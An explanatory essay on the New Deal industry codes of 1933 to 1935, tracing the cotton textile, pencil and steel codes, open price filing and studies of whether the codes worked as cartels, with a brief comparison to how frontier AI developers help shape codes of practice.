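# New Deal Industry Codes and Codes of Practice for Frontier AI

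## What a government-backed industry code is, and how the 1933 law used them

A co-written code is a set of rules that firms draft for themselves, alone or jointly with officials, and the state gives some legal effect. The United States once tried to run most of its industry this way. In June 1933, during the Great Depression, the U.S. Congress passed the *National Industrial Recovery Act* (the 1933 Act), under which trade associations wrote "codes of fair competition" for their own industries. Once the President approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry, including those that had opposed it, and the antitrust laws no longer applied to what firms did under it. A new federal agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), negotiated and enforced the codes until the Supreme Court ended the system in May 1935. By then the codes covered more than 550 industries with about 22 million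 workers, according to *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board* (Hannon, 2010).

### The range of industry-written rules

Industry-written rules differ mainly in how much force the state lends them.

| Type | Whom it binds | What the state adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | Firms that choose to join | Nothing | A trade association's code of ethics |
| Voluntary code with legal benefits | Firms that sign | An easier way to show compliance with a law | The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI |
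| A company's own rules made enforceable | The company that wrote them | Penalties for departing from them | American laws that rest on AI developers' safety frameworks |
| Industry rules made law for everyone | Every firm in the industry | Fines and court orders | The codes of 1933 to 1935 |

Pure self-regulation does not count as a co-written code, because the state plays no part in it. It is still a useful baseline for judging what state backing adds.

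A code's effect on competition depends mainly on how it treats firms that did not help draft it. Such firms can stay out of a trade association. They can also decline to sign a voluntary code, though they must then prove some other way that they obey the law. The 1933 Act required these firms to follow the code their competitors had written and made violations an offence.

### Two expectations about rules that firms write

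The main arguments for letting firms write rules are that people inside an industry know its processes and tricks better than legislators do, and that they are more likely to keep rules they helped to write. Donald Richberg, the NRA's general counsel, made the first argument when he said that "thousands of businessmen themselves should know better than any small group of lawmakers" which joint efforts would bring recovery. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008), a study of how the codes later broke down, quotes the remark.

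The argument from consent still has official support in the United States. According to *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, a rule is likely to be easier to put into effect and less likely to end in court if the agency and the affected interests reach consensus on it. This claim is based on reasoning, not measured results. These talks also generally take place before the ordinary public comment period, so outsiders can still comment.

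The same inside knowledge also supports the opposite expectation, because firms that understand an industry know which rules will hurt their rivals. Even a rule that serves a good purpose can do this if it burdens competitors more than the firms that drafted it. A weekly reporting duty is little work for a large firm with an accounts department, but it takes up a small owner's evenings. Economists call a cost or rule a barrier to entry if it falls only on new firms or burdens them more than established ones. The New Deal codes contained some blunt examples. Taylor and Klein cite the iron and steel code, which barred members from starting to build new blast furnaces or other new steelmaking capacity. Hannon recounts a subtler complaint from small manufacturers. Many of them survived by charging less than large firms, and a minimum price that matched the large firms' prices took away their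 only advantage.

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition among themselves, usually by keeping prices high or output low. Cartels tend to fall apart because, although all the members profit from high prices, each can profit more by quietly undercutting the others. The others can retaliate by cutting their own prices, but this hurts them too. They cannot take a cheat to court either, because US antitrust law, which dates from the Sherman Act of 1890, makes most such agreements illegal.

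An antitrust exemption lifts that ban for particular firms or conduct. The 1933 Act went much further. Taylor and Klein point out that it was illegal to deviate from a code, so rivals might not need to punish a firm that did.

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because the industry supplies much of the agency's information and attends every meeting, while each consumer has too little at stake to do so. Industry hardly needed to capture the NRA, because it already ran much of the code system. According to the National Archives' *Records of the National Recovery Administration*, every code set up a code authority, made up of people the industry's members selected and one or two non-voting government representatives. Existing trade associations sponsored most of these authorities, which collected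 statistics, recommended ways to stabilise prices and helped the NRA enforce the code.

### The bargain in the 1933 Act

The idea of government-backed industry codes came out of the First World War, when the federal government set competition rules aside and coordinated production with large companies through the War Industries Board. Kirat and Marty trace its later development in *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)*. In the 1920s trade associations circulated price and cost information among their members, at some risk under the Sherman Act, and Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, defended such coordination. During the Depression Gerald Swope, the head of General Electric, proposed giving the associations immunity from antitrust suits and making their coordination binding on every firm in a sector. Hoover, by then president, rejected the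 plan because it was compulsory. Franklin Roosevelt revived the project in 1933.

Roosevelt's advisers believed that cut-throat competition was worsening the Depression. Firms sold below cost and cut wages to survive, which left workers with less to spend. Phenomenal World's *The First New Deal* (2024) explains that the advisers wanted price floors to give businesses enough margin to pay wages and keep people on, and expected better wages to restore demand. Taylor and Klein object that higher wages would presumably make unemployment worse. But many businessmen, economists and politicians at the time believed that high wages would lead to recovery.

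The U.S. Congress applied this reasoning by offering industries a trade. Section 5 of the Act exempted every approved code, and any action that complied with it, from the antitrust laws while the Act ran and for sixty days afterwards. Section 3 made each code the standard for its whole industry. In return, section 7(a) required every code to include labour terms. Employees gained the right to organise and to bargain collectively through representatives they chose. Employers could not make a job conditional on joining a company union or staying out of an independent one. They also had to observe the maximum hours, minimum pay and other conditions that the President approved or prescribed.

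Under section 3(a), "one or more trade or industrial associations or groups" could apply to the President for approval of a code. Before approving it, he had to find that the association placed no unfair restrictions on membership and was "truly representative" of its industry. He also had to find that the code would further the purposes of the Act and did not aim to promote monopoly or to eliminate, oppress or discriminate against small enterprises. No code could permit monopolies or monopolistic practices. Suppliers, customers and others at different stages of the trade kept their right to a hearing before the President approved a code that affected them. He could attach conditions to protect consumers, competitors and employees, and under section 10(b) he could later cancel or change his approval.

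Congress forbade monopolistic codes, but section 5 suspended the laws that the government would normally have used against them, and the Act gave the President no test for telling a fair code from a monopolistic one. The Senate Finance Committee did see part of the danger. Its *National Industrial Recovery Bill* report records that the committee enlarged the declaration of policy to promote the fullest use of industry's "present productive capacity" and so avoid undue restriction of production. That wording protected only existing plant, so the steelmakers could still argue that a ban on new furnaces was consistent with the Act.

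An industry that proposed no code risked having the government impose one. Section 3(d) allowed the President to prescribe a code on his own motion, or after a complaint of abuses, once he had given public notice and held a hearing. The International Labour Office's *National Recovery Measures in the United States* (1933), a compendium of the new laws, summarized section 3 as allowing associations to submit codes and the President to impose them if they did not.

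Breaking a code was a misdemeanour under section 3(f), punishable by a fine of up to $500 for each offence, and each day of violation counted as a separate offence. Taylor and Klein calculate that $500 would buy 1,250 hours of labour at 40 cents an hour, the minimum wage the NRA suggested. Section 3(f) provides only for fines. Taylor and Klein also list imprisonment as a penalty, citing section 10, but the six-month term in that section applies to breaches of the President's rules and regulations. Federal attorneys could also ask a district court to stop a violation.

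For one year, section 4(b) allowed the President to require every firm in an industry with destructive wage or price cutting to hold a licence. Anyone who traded without one faced up to six months in jail. In practice, the administration relied more on the Blue Eagle, an emblem that complying firms could display, and urged shoppers to look for it.

### From trade association to President

Hugh S. Johnson, a retired brigadier general who had helped draft the conscription law of 1917, ran the NRA. A code began as an association's draft. An NRA deputy administrator took charge of it, negotiated with the association and eventually reported his findings to Johnson. According to EBSCO's *National Recovery Administration*, the agency's Code Analysis Division checked that the draft contained the labour terms that section 7 required, and advisory boards also reviewed it. The board representing consumers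 had little influence. The NRA then advertised and held a public hearing, after which Johnson took the code to Roosevelt.

Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's secretary of labor, recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that she had to insist on a public hearing for every code and that Johnson agreed unwillingly. He changed his mind after the first one, on cotton textiles, when he saw how much publicity it brought.

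The *Code of Fair Competition for the Radio Broadcasting Industry* (1933), for example, took ninety days to go from submission to signature. The National Association of Broadcasters submitted its draft on 29 August 1933, and the NRA held a hearing in Washington on 27 September. After revisions, Johnson sent the code to Roosevelt on 23 November, and Roosevelt signed it four days later. Johnson's covering letter in the code also shows how loosely the phrase "truly representative" could be applied. The association was the only one in the industry, and it represented about 45 per cent of stations but more than 83 per cent of the business. The code also bound the stations outside the association, which were the majority but did roughly a sixth of the industry's business.

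Roosevelt seems to have reviewed the codes only lightly. When he approved the *Code of Fair Competition for the Ladder Manufacturing Industry* (1933), he adopted all of Johnson's findings in a formal paragraph. By February 1934 some codes no longer needed his signature. A volume of the NRA's *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934) contains an order for the makers of corrugated and solid fibre shipping containers that Johnson signed himself, on the recommendation of a division administrator. He could do so because Section 2(b) of the Act let the President delegate any of his powers under the industrial title.

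### Seven hundred applications in six weeks

The government received more than 700 code applications within the first six weeks, according to Taylor and Klein, who cite an earlier study by Donald Brand. The agency that received them had not existed before the middle of June. A 1937 government study found about 130 categories of trade-practice rule in the codes. The most common was open price filing, under which a firm reported its prices and any price changes to the code authority. Other rules were as narrow as the handkerchief code's definition of a hand-rolled hem.

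A rushed official could confirm that a draft code contained a minimum wage, but judging whether a clause on costs or price lists would hurt small firms required knowledge of the trade, and the people with that knowledge had written the clause. Taylor and Klein conclude that administrators could not review every provision, and that the early codes therefore come closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written.

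The government had caused some of this itself. Officials urged everybody to have a code, Perkins recalled in the Columbia University interview. Small industries then brought in drafts and asked why they could not go ahead. This took up time while codes for basic industries such as coal were still pending.

The NRA continued to scrutinize codes after approving them, and sometimes did so before a provision took effect. One order, reproduced on greentransportation.info, approved a supplementary code but suspended its waiting period for new price lists for sixty days, or until the NRA finished studying the question. But the paperwork kept growing. Hannon quotes a tally of 11,000 orders interpreting 546 codes, about twenty per code, from an agency with a staff of about 4,500.

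Counts of the codes vary, mainly because some include supplementary codes and others don't. The figure of 546 appears to cover only the main codes, which the National Recovery Administration (NRA) numbered in a single series. The autumn volume of the NRA's *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934) had reached number 531, for stained and leaded glass, by 6 November, and it listed supplementary codes separately. Taylor and Klein's total of 765 includes the supplements, which typically adapted a main code to one branch of an industry. The National Archives holds files on 757 industries and trades with approved codes, a number so close to 765 that it probably includes the branches too. It also holds files on roughly 1,800 industries and trades whose proposed codes were never approved. Some of those proposals may have failed on their merits, and others may have run out of time.

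### Why the comparison with AI arises

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are in a similar position to the trade associations of 1933. They know their technology better than the officials who supervise them, and they help shape the rules through the EU's code of practice and through American laws that rely on developers' own safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. This raises an old worry that rules written with the help of leading firms will mainly protect those firms. The main limit of the comparison is that the New Deal codes aimed at economic recovery and labour standards, not technical safety. An inspector could check a wage against a payroll, whereas AI developers and regulators are still working out how to test for some of the dangers their rules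 address. The 1930s therefore provide much stronger evidence on who writes the rules, whom the rules shut out and whether firms obey them than on whether an industry's safety tests work.

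## The cotton textile code: better working conditions in exchange for limits on output

Roosevelt approved the first code, for cotton mills, on 9 July 1933, a little over three weeks after the Act became law. The code ended child labour in the industry, shortened the working week to 40 hours and raised most workers' pay. It is the clearest case of a public gain among the New Deal codes, but it also restricted output by limiting how long each mill could run its machines.

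### What the mills proposed

The Cotton-Textile Institute, the mills' trade association, drafted the code, and its main ideas were older than the Act. In the spring of 1933 the Institute's directors endorsed a 40-hour working week and an 80-hour weekly limit on mill operations. But Time magazine reported that George Sloan, the Institute's head, could win over the owners of only ten million of the industry's 30 million spindles. The industry measured its capacity in spindles, which twist fibre into yarn. Sloan planned to approach Roosevelt once he had 20 million.

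A mill that shortened its hours alone would lose orders to mills that did not, and one that raised wages alone would have to charge more for the same cloth. Roosevelt (1933), in *Statement on Approving the First N.R.A. Code*, gave this as the reason years of effort against child labour had failed. He said the new law allowed "employers to do by agreement that which none of them could do separately".

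The code set a minimum wage of $12 a week in the South and $13 in the North for 40 hours' work, or 30 and 32.5 cents an hour. Mills could not employ anyone under 16 or run their productive machinery for more than two 40-hour shifts a week. They also had to pay workers who already earned more than the minimum as much for 40 hours as they had earned in the longer week before the code (Hinrichs, 1938, *Wages in Cotton-Goods Manufacturing*). Hourly pay for these workers therefore rose 35 per cent at a mill that had worked 54 hours a week, and 20 per cent at one that had worked 48.

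These terms fell well short of what Hugh Johnson, the head of the NRA, had asked for. In a radio speech that June, he had suggested 32 hours' work for $14.40, according to Time's *INDUSTRY*. That is 45 cents an hour, 50% more than the southern minimum. The other industries that submitted codes that month did not meet Johnson's standard either.

The mills also won a concession on how long the code would last. Roosevelt's first approval was to lapse after four months unless he renewed it. *Executive Order 6206-A* (Roosevelt, 1933) removed this condition at the applicants' request on 16 July, the day before the code took effect. Roosevelt could still cancel the code, but the industry no longer had to seek renewal in November.

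*Complete Regulation of American Industries*, a newspaper report from Washington dated 12 July, said the code covered 77 per cent of the industry. This was probably the share that had agreed to the code, since an approved code bound every mill. Sloan then chaired the committee that administered the code while still speaking for the Institute. Workers and consumers were not represented on the committee, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Textile Strike of 1934*.

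### Why a limit on machines was a limit on output

A 40-hour limit on each worker does not by itself limit a mill's output, because the owner can hire a third crew and run the same looms for 120 hours a week. The separate cap on machine hours prevented this. A mill already running three 40-hour shifts had to cut its running time by a third, and one running two 54-hour shifts had to cut it by about a quarter.

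The cap served a real labour purpose by ending the third shift, and with it much of the industry's night work. It also made the 40-hour week easier to enforce, because an inspector could see from the road whether a mill was running at three in the morning. And it spread the available orders over more mills, so that towns did not go without work while mills elsewhere ran around the clock.

But the cap also kept cloth off the market. An owner who ran one shift gave up nothing and faced less competition from busier rivals. The cap hurt owners who had planned to run good machinery day and night. Looms cost the same to buy however long they run, so a mill limited to 80 hours a week has to spread that cost over less cloth than one running 120. Matching the output of a three-shift mill now required 50% more machines. This made it more expensive to enter the industry or expand within it, and protected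 owners with spare capacity.

The minimum wage also narrowed the pay gap between northern and southern mills. Mills had been moving south for decades, partly in search of cheaper labour. By Hinrichs's figures, the cotton-growing states made 32 per cent of the fine yarn produced for sale in 1914 and 88 per cent in 1935. The typical southern worker earned 71 per cent of the northern hourly wage just before the code and 84 per cent a month later. Northern owners had a commercial reason to support higher wages, because the rise cost their southern competitors more.

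The 80-hour cap was later lowered for parts of the industry. In December 1933 the NRA issued an emergency order that further limited printing machines in the branch that finishes cloth. The *Codes of Fair Competition* list this order beside a similar cut for silk mills, and include later orders that reduced machine hours for mills making carded yarn, wide bed sheeting and fine goods. These orders are the best evidence that the industry used the cap to manage supply. Workers already had a 40-hour week with two full shifts, so a further cut could not improve it, and those paid by the hour lost wages.

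### What happened to pay, hours and output

Wages rose almost immediately. Hinrichs, the chief economist of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared hourly earnings in July 1933, just before the code, with earnings in August and in later years. The last column below is the sum of his figures for southern workers who earned less than 30 cents an hour, the code's minimum in the South.

| Date | Median hourly pay, North (cents) | Median hourly pay, South (cents) | Southern workers below 30 cents |
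|---|---|---|---|
| July 1933 | 25.8 | 18.3 | 90% |
| August 1933 | 38.4 | 32.4 | 9% |
| August 1934 | 39.5 | 32.7 | 7% |
| April 1937 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 14% |
| August 1938 | 40.4 | 33.5 | 24% |

Only the code can plausibly explain a 77 per cent rise in the southern median wage within a month. Across all the industries under the NRA, average wages rose by about 23 per cent in the first year, from about 35 to 43 cents an hour. The lowest-paid cotton workers gained most. In July the lowest-paid quarter of southern workers had earned no more than 14.4 cents an hour, so the 30-cent minimum at least doubled their pay. As a side effect, many skilled jobs now paid hardly more than unskilled ones. In August more than two-fifths of southern workers earned between 30 and 32.5 cents an hour.

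These figures come from mills that volunteered them, and compliance may have been better there than at other mills. Union accounts were much bleaker. *A Million Workers Say Strike* (Reeve, 1934), an article in the left-wing magazine *New Masses*, cites reports to the union that Alabama textile workers averaged $7.30 for a 30-hour week, or about 24 cents an hour, well below the legal minimum. Some of the gap may have been lawful, because the code exempted learners and certain unskilled workers from the basic rate, but the two accounts are too far apart for exemptions to explain all of it.

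A southern worker on the median wage earned $9.88 for a 54-hour week before the code and $12.96 for a 40-hour week after it, a rise of 31 per cent. By the summer of 1934, however, the committee had cut many workers from 40 hours to 30, whether or not they wanted the extra free time. At that year's median rate, 30 hours paid $9.81, slightly less than the 54-hour week had paid before the code.

Evidence on child labour is thinner. Roosevelt announced its abolition on the day he approved the code, before anyone could have checked whether mills had stopped employing children. The minimum wage removed the main reason for hiring children, which was that they cost less than adults. Officials treated the change as real. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Monthly Labor Review* reported that in September 1934 Governor Ely of Massachusetts called for agreements between states to secure reforms that the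 codes had made only temporarily, including the end of child labour.

American mills used 2,463 million pounds of raw cotton in 1932, 3,053 million in 1933 and 2,655 million in 1934, according to Hinrichs. The 13 per cent fall in 1934, the code's first full calendar year, is consistent with a deliberate restriction of supply, but mills still used more cotton that year than in 1932. A strike also closed about half the industry for three weeks in September 1934, so the annual totals cannot isolate the machine-hour cap's effect on output.

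### Complaints that went back to the mill owners

Workers complained most about the "stretch-out", the practice of giving each worker more looms or spindles to tend, which the code did not effectively control. Managers had used it before 1933, and the code gave them a stronger reason to do so. They could no longer cut the hourly wage below the minimum or run the machines longer, but they could still use the stretch-out to lower the labour cost of each yard of cloth.

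Workers had to take their complaints to a system that the industry controlled. The National Cotton Textile Industrial Relations Board was supposed to deal with labour disputes, but it worked through the code authority, which mill owners headed. In the year before the strike, the authority received nearly 4,000 complaints, investigated 96 and settled one in the worker's favour, according to Macmillan's *Seeking the American Promise*, a teaching text. Many of the complaints may have been weak or outside the code's terms, but the authority investigated too few to know which.

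Macmillan's conclusion that mills widely ignored the code seems too broad, given the wage figures. Most of the reporting mills paid the minimum wage, which anyone could check against a pay packet. Compliance was much poorer where violations were harder to prove, as when a manager added looms to a worker's load or found a pretext for dismissing a union member.

### Section 7(a) and the strike of September 1934

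Section 7(a) had promised workers the rights to organise and bargain, and cotton workers took that promise seriously. Membership of the United Textile Workers grew from 27,500 in 1932 to 270,000 in 1934, according to the North Carolina History Project. But section 7(a) did not expressly require an employer to recognise a union or reach an agreement with it, and the mills generally did neither.

The union voted to strike in August 1934. It demanded a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, an end to the stretch-out, and recognition of the union. The industry's labour board offered to mediate, but the union said it no longer had confidence in that board. A separate federal body, the National Labor Relations Board, then invited both sides to a conference in Washington. The union accepted, but the Cotton-Textile Institute declined.

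The strike began on 3 September. Two days later Roosevelt appointed a board of inquiry under John Winant, the Republican governor of New Hampshire. The union offered to let the board arbitrate if all the mills closed first. Time reported that Sloan called this condition "utterly impossible from every standpoint". The size of the demand only partly explains the refusal. When the board met employers on 11 and 12 September and offered to work out terms acceptable to both sides, they still would not arbitrate.

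By then the dispute had turned violent. Police and deputies shot strikers in Rhode Island, and in Georgia Governor Eugene Talmadge declared martial law and called out 4,000 guardsmen, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *General Textile Strike of 1934*. Mills began to reopen under armed protection. Time's *Labor Claims Credit* put the death toll at 15.

Winant's board reported on 17 September. It found that working conditions had improved greatly under the code and recommended no immediate change in hours or wages, according to Time's *Labor Workings of Peace*. It declined to recommend industry-wide recognition of the union and proposed that workers settle representation mill by mill. It sided with the strikers on the complaints system, stating that "investigation of labor complaints against management by management itself cannot be defended", and wanted an impartial Textile Labor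 Relations Board to take over the handling of complaints. It also proposed that no mill increase a worker's load before February 1935 without a special committee's approval.

The union called off the strike and claimed victory. Roosevelt appointed the new labour board, and government agencies began to study wages and mill profits. But about 80,000 returning strikers, mainly in the South, found their mills closed or not hiring. Section 7(a) had helped the union recruit these workers but did not get them their jobs back.

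### A social gain or the price of a cartel?

On the favourable reading, the code freed mill owners from a competition that none of them could leave on their own. Phenomenal World argues more generally that firms can compete over product quality or over labour costs, and that the law helps decide which. The speed of the wage rise supports this reading, as does the failure of the voluntary plan, since mills with two-thirds of the industry's spindles stayed out until the government stepped in.

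On the hostile reading, the industry accepted higher wages to get permission to restrict output. The Institute had wanted the machine-hour cap before the Act existed, and its committee tightened the cap even though doing so reduced workers' pay. Papadimitriou and Hannsgen (2009), in *The New New Deal Fracas*, defend the New Deal against the charge that it prolonged the Depression, but they concede much of this case. They write that boards without labour members usually drafted the wage and hour rules, and that industry generally flouted the Act's labour provisions. The cotton industry flouted the provisions on union rights much more than the minimum wage.

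Both readings fit parts of the code. Raising wages and ending child labour required a rule that bound every mill, but not a limit on machines. The limit may still have been necessary to get the mills' consent, which mattered in 1933 because Congress could not count on being able to order the reforms. The Supreme Court had already struck down two federal attempts to suppress child labour.

### What outlasted the code

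Some mills cut wages soon after the code lapsed in May 1935, but most did not return to 1933 pay. Even after a round of wage cuts of about 10 per cent, three-quarters of southern workers still earned at least 30 cents an hour in August 1938. Hinrichs found northern wages bunching again at 32.5 cents, the code's northern minimum, three years after the code lapsed.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 included the union rights of section 7(a), and the government enforced it more rigorously. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 then made the other labour gains permanent, but it did not limit machine hours. It barred most employment of children under 16 in industries that sold across state lines. It also required overtime pay beyond 44 hours a week, a threshold that fell to 40 by 1940. Its first national minimum wage was only 25 cents an hour, less than the cotton code had required in the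 South, but industry committees could recommend higher rates. The first committee dealt with textiles, and in 1939 its work led to a minimum of 32.5 cents for mills in both the North and South.

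## The pencil code and the evidence on whether codes worked as cartels

The makers of wood-cased pencils submitted a code on 23 August 1933. Its minimum pay, between 30 and 32.5 cents an hour, matched the cotton code's, but it restricted competition far more openly. Jason Taylor, who also co-wrote the study of how the codes broke down, picked the pencil code at random from a stack of several hundred. In *Cartels or Fair Competition?* (1999), he concluded that it would have left pencil makers with almost no competition.

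### What the pencil makers asked for

The Lead Pencil Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the draft code. Pencil factories were running at 35 per cent of capacity, and the Institute blamed the makers of cheap, poor pencils for driving better ones out of business. The complaint was plausible, since a shopper cannot judge a lead through the wood. Standard grades would have helped, but the draft went well beyond grading.

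The pencil code fixed a pencil's length and diameter, the thickness of its lead and the maximum size of its eraser. A firm that tried to win customers with an eraser above the maximum size would have broken the code. Makers also had to sell their pencils unsharpened or charge an extra 25 cents a gross, and they could not put special labels on the packages.

A "plan of allocation" then gave each factory a maximum percentage of the industry's sales, so no firm could grow much at another's expense. Factories that entered the trade after the 1933 Act became law got no share, so they would have had no lawful way to sell what they made. Established firms could not expand either until the industry, which started at 35 per cent of capacity, had run at 80 per cent for six months.

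Any firm could gain by selling more than its share, so the draft gave the Institute ways to watch its members. Each firm had to publish a price list and report any change to the Institute, which would tell the other firms. Firms also had to report their production, orders, shipments, stocks and prices every month, and an accountant from the Institute would audit them every quarter. The draft banned tied sales, "lavish" entertainment and charging different customers different prices, which are ways of giving a discount without changing the price list.

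One clause in the pencil code barred firms from bidding for each other's employees, so a skilled worker could not use a rival's offer to get a raise. The Act was supposed to increase pay, but this clause would have held it down for anyone who earned more than the minimum.

### What the NRA approved

The draft changed a good deal over the next six months. The National Recovery Administration's *Proposed code of fair competition for wood-cased lead pencil industry* (1933) was a revision dated 14 October and went to a public hearing on 6 November. Hugh Johnson approved the final version, the agency's *Code of Fair Competition for the Wood Cased Lead Pencil Manufacturing Industry* (1934), on 17 February.

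| Subject | Draft of August 1933 | Approved code of February 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard specifications | Written into the code | Left to the code authority, subject to approval by the NRA and the federal Bureau of Standards |
| Sales quotas | A maximum share for each factory | None |
| New factories | No share of sales | No restriction |
| Expansion | Only after six months at 80% of capacity | No restriction |
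| Price lists | Published, with changes reported to the Institute | Filed with the code authority, with no sales below the filed price |
| Monthly reports | Required | Required, under code names that hid each firm from its rivals |
| Audits | Every quarter, by the Institute's accountant | None by the Institute, but the NRA could inspect firms' books |
| Hiring rivals' workers | Banned | No restriction |

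The signed code lacked the clauses that would have done most to keep new firms out. Taylor's account of the August draft is good evidence of what the pencil makers wanted, but they got only part of it. Johnson also suspended nine of the remaining clauses when he signed the code. Several of the nine set maximum discounts, and one would have required dealers to promise not to undercut the manufacturer's own prices on cheap pencils.

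The remaining code was still far from open competition. The industry chose the seven voting members of the code authority, which could, with the NRA's agreement, set a minimum price for any pencil that retailed at five cents or less. The authority had to reject any price list that went below the minimum. In return, the industry had to keep selling pencils at the customary prices, which started at a cent each. Johnson assured Roosevelt that consumers would gain because quality would become "more of a factor in competition than price".

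Some of the surviving rules on advertising look trivial, but they limited how firms could get dealers' attention, which a new pencil maker needs much more than an established one does. Firms could print colour only on the covers of their catalogues, could not contribute to their customers' newspaper advertisements and could not exhibit at dealers' conventions. Another rule stopped firms from copying a rival's novel pencil for twelve months, which may have encouraged new designs.

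### Steel's ban on new furnaces

The steel code included the kind of limit on capacity that pencil makers lost. The American Iron and Steel Institute presented the code on 15 July 1933, and Roosevelt approved it five weeks later. The National Recovery Administration's *Code of Fair Competition for the Iron and Steel Industry* (1933) banned new furnaces until existing plant could no longer meet demand, unless the President suspended the ban.

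The steel industry had run at 15 per cent of capacity or less during the previous winter, and at a little over 50 per cent in July. With so many furnaces idle, the ban can have reduced steel output only slightly in the short run. It mainly affected anyone who hoped to enter the industry with plant that was cheaper to run, and existing firms that wanted to outgrow their rivals.

The largest firms also controlled any change to the rules. Each member had one vote for every $500,000 of steel it had sold in the United States in the previous year, with a minimum of one. A company with sales of $50 million therefore had 100 votes, and one with sales of $900,000 had one. Amendments needed three-quarters of the votes. Members shared the costs of running the code in proportion to their votes, but the Institute's board of directors ran it.

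A member that sold below its listed price owed damages of $10 a ton. The money went into a common fund that reduced the fees of members that had not broken the rule, so every firm had a small financial reason to report a price-cutter. Under the code's basing-point system, the buyer paid the listed price at a named place plus rail freight from there to the point of delivery. This allowed mills in different towns to quote the same delivered price.

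K. M. Simpson, the deputy administrator who handled the code, told Johnson that the pricing rules would probably make prices firmer, which would bring "substantial increases in profits". He saw these as partial compensation for higher labour costs. He reported protests against the pricing rules but recommended approval with a 90-day trial period, and found that the code would not permit monopolistic practices.

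### How open price filing discourages price cuts

By Taylor's count, 451 codes required open price filing, while 91 contained production quotas. The code authority made the filed prices available to a firm's rivals. Under price filing, each firm still chooses its own price, but it can expect to gain less from a cut because its rivals can see it.

Suppose two sellers each sell 100 units a month at $10, and each unit costs $6 to make. The first seller is thinking of charging $9.

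| What happens | First seller's price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither seller cuts | $10 | 100 | $400 |
| The first cuts in secret and wins 80 extra sales | $9 | 180 | $540 |
| The first announces the cut and the second matches it | $9 | 100 | $300 |

A price cut raises a seller's profit only while it stays secret. If the rival takes three months to find out, the first seller gains $420, enough to cover just over four months of lower profits after the rival matches the price. Under price filing, the rival can match the cut immediately. The first seller would lose $100 a month from the start, so neither seller cuts and customers go on paying $10.

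The length of notice matters. The steel code required members to file a new price at least ten days before it took effect. The pencil code let a new price take effect at once, so a firm that moved quickly had a little time before its rivals reacted. Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, add that a waiting period gave the code authority and the other firms time to talk a firm out of a price cut.

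Price filing can also help buyers. A small shop can check the filed list to see whether a chain store is getting better terms, and can compare suppliers without writing to each one. This works best when there are many buyers and sellers can change their filed prices at any time. When there are few sellers and they must give long notice of price changes, the sellers learn more from the list than the buyers do.

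The government eventually let firms sell below their filed prices to public buyers, but not to private customers. A notice from the National Recovery Administration described an executive order of 29 June 1934 that allowed bids on public contracts at up to 15 per cent below the filed price.

The example also shows how this kind of cooperation can fail. A matched price cut might attract new customers. With costs of $6 a unit, each seller would need to sell a third more to make up for the lower price, but a seller with costs of $4 would need to sell only a fifth more. Efficient firms therefore have more reason to cut prices, and an industry whose members have very different costs will struggle to agree on a price. Barbara Alexander's 1997 article on "failed cooperation" under the NRA is about such industries.

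### What happened to output and prices

The statistical evidence is mixed, but most later work finds that the codes did restrict competition. Taylor's 1999 study, the most sceptical of his studies, used monthly national figures from April 1927 to April 1937. He compared the months when the Act was in force with the other months, allowing for wages, the money supply, government spending and other influences. He found that the codes had no statistically significant effect on prices, durable goods output or hours worked. He took this as support for the historian Donald Brand's argument that firms soon stopped obeying the codes.

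By contrast, *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal* (Taylor, 2002) found that manufacturing output fell under the codes, as the standard theory of cartels predicts. It found no support in the New Deal evidence for a rival theory, under which a cartel can raise output by giving its members steadier orders and letting them use cheaper production methods.

*Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Taylor 2007) is the most useful study for comparing codes. It tracks 66 industries month by month. Output grew significantly more slowly in months when an industry had a code. Industries with complex codes restricted output more successfully than those with simple ones. The most effective provisions were limits on new capacity, production quotas and requirements to file data with a central board. Data filing worked only until the spring of 1934, when compliance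 collapsed.

Two of those three provisions were in the pencil makers' draft but not in the approved code. The third survived, but Johnson signed the code in February 1934, so it can have had only a few weeks to work. The steelmakers kept their limit on capacity and had their data filing in place from the previous summer. On this evidence, the changes to the pencil code probably mattered a good deal, though the study compares groups of industries and cannot establish what happened in any single one.

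The link with complex codes may be only partly causal, because an industry that was already good at cooperating could also have been better at writing a long code. Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, give this some support. They found that industries that already had a trade association were more successful at cutting output or raising prices, and that industries without one were generally unable to collude, even with the government's permission.

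Studies of profit margins suggest, at least at first sight, that the codes did not work as cartels. Matthew Krepps, whose 1997 article is Taylor's source for figures on price filing, found that the codes had no effect on margins. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, also found no change in the margin between price and cost at individual macaroni plants, but they did find other signs of collusion. Plants' prices responded less to changes in their costs, differed less from one plant to another and stayed the same for longer.

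The macaroni industry's code authority later pleaded with the government to prosecute firms that ignored the code. Vickers and Ziebarth's results nevertheless suggest that many plants followed a common price, though they do not show that the price was high enough to make the plants more profitable. Vickers, Ziebarth and Mark Chicu had also argued in 2013 that cement makers colluded under the NRA.

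### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Margins are a poor guide to collusion when a code raises wages and prices together. Suppose higher wages push a firm's cost per unit from $6 to $7.20, and it raises its price from $10 to $12. Its margin is 40 per cent of the price before and after, so a test of margins would not detect the collusion. Yet a firm that passed on only its extra costs would have charged $11.20, 80 cents less. An unchanged margin can also mean that the firms tried to collude and failed. Researchers need other evidence to tell these cases apart, such as the behaviour of prices in the macaroni study.

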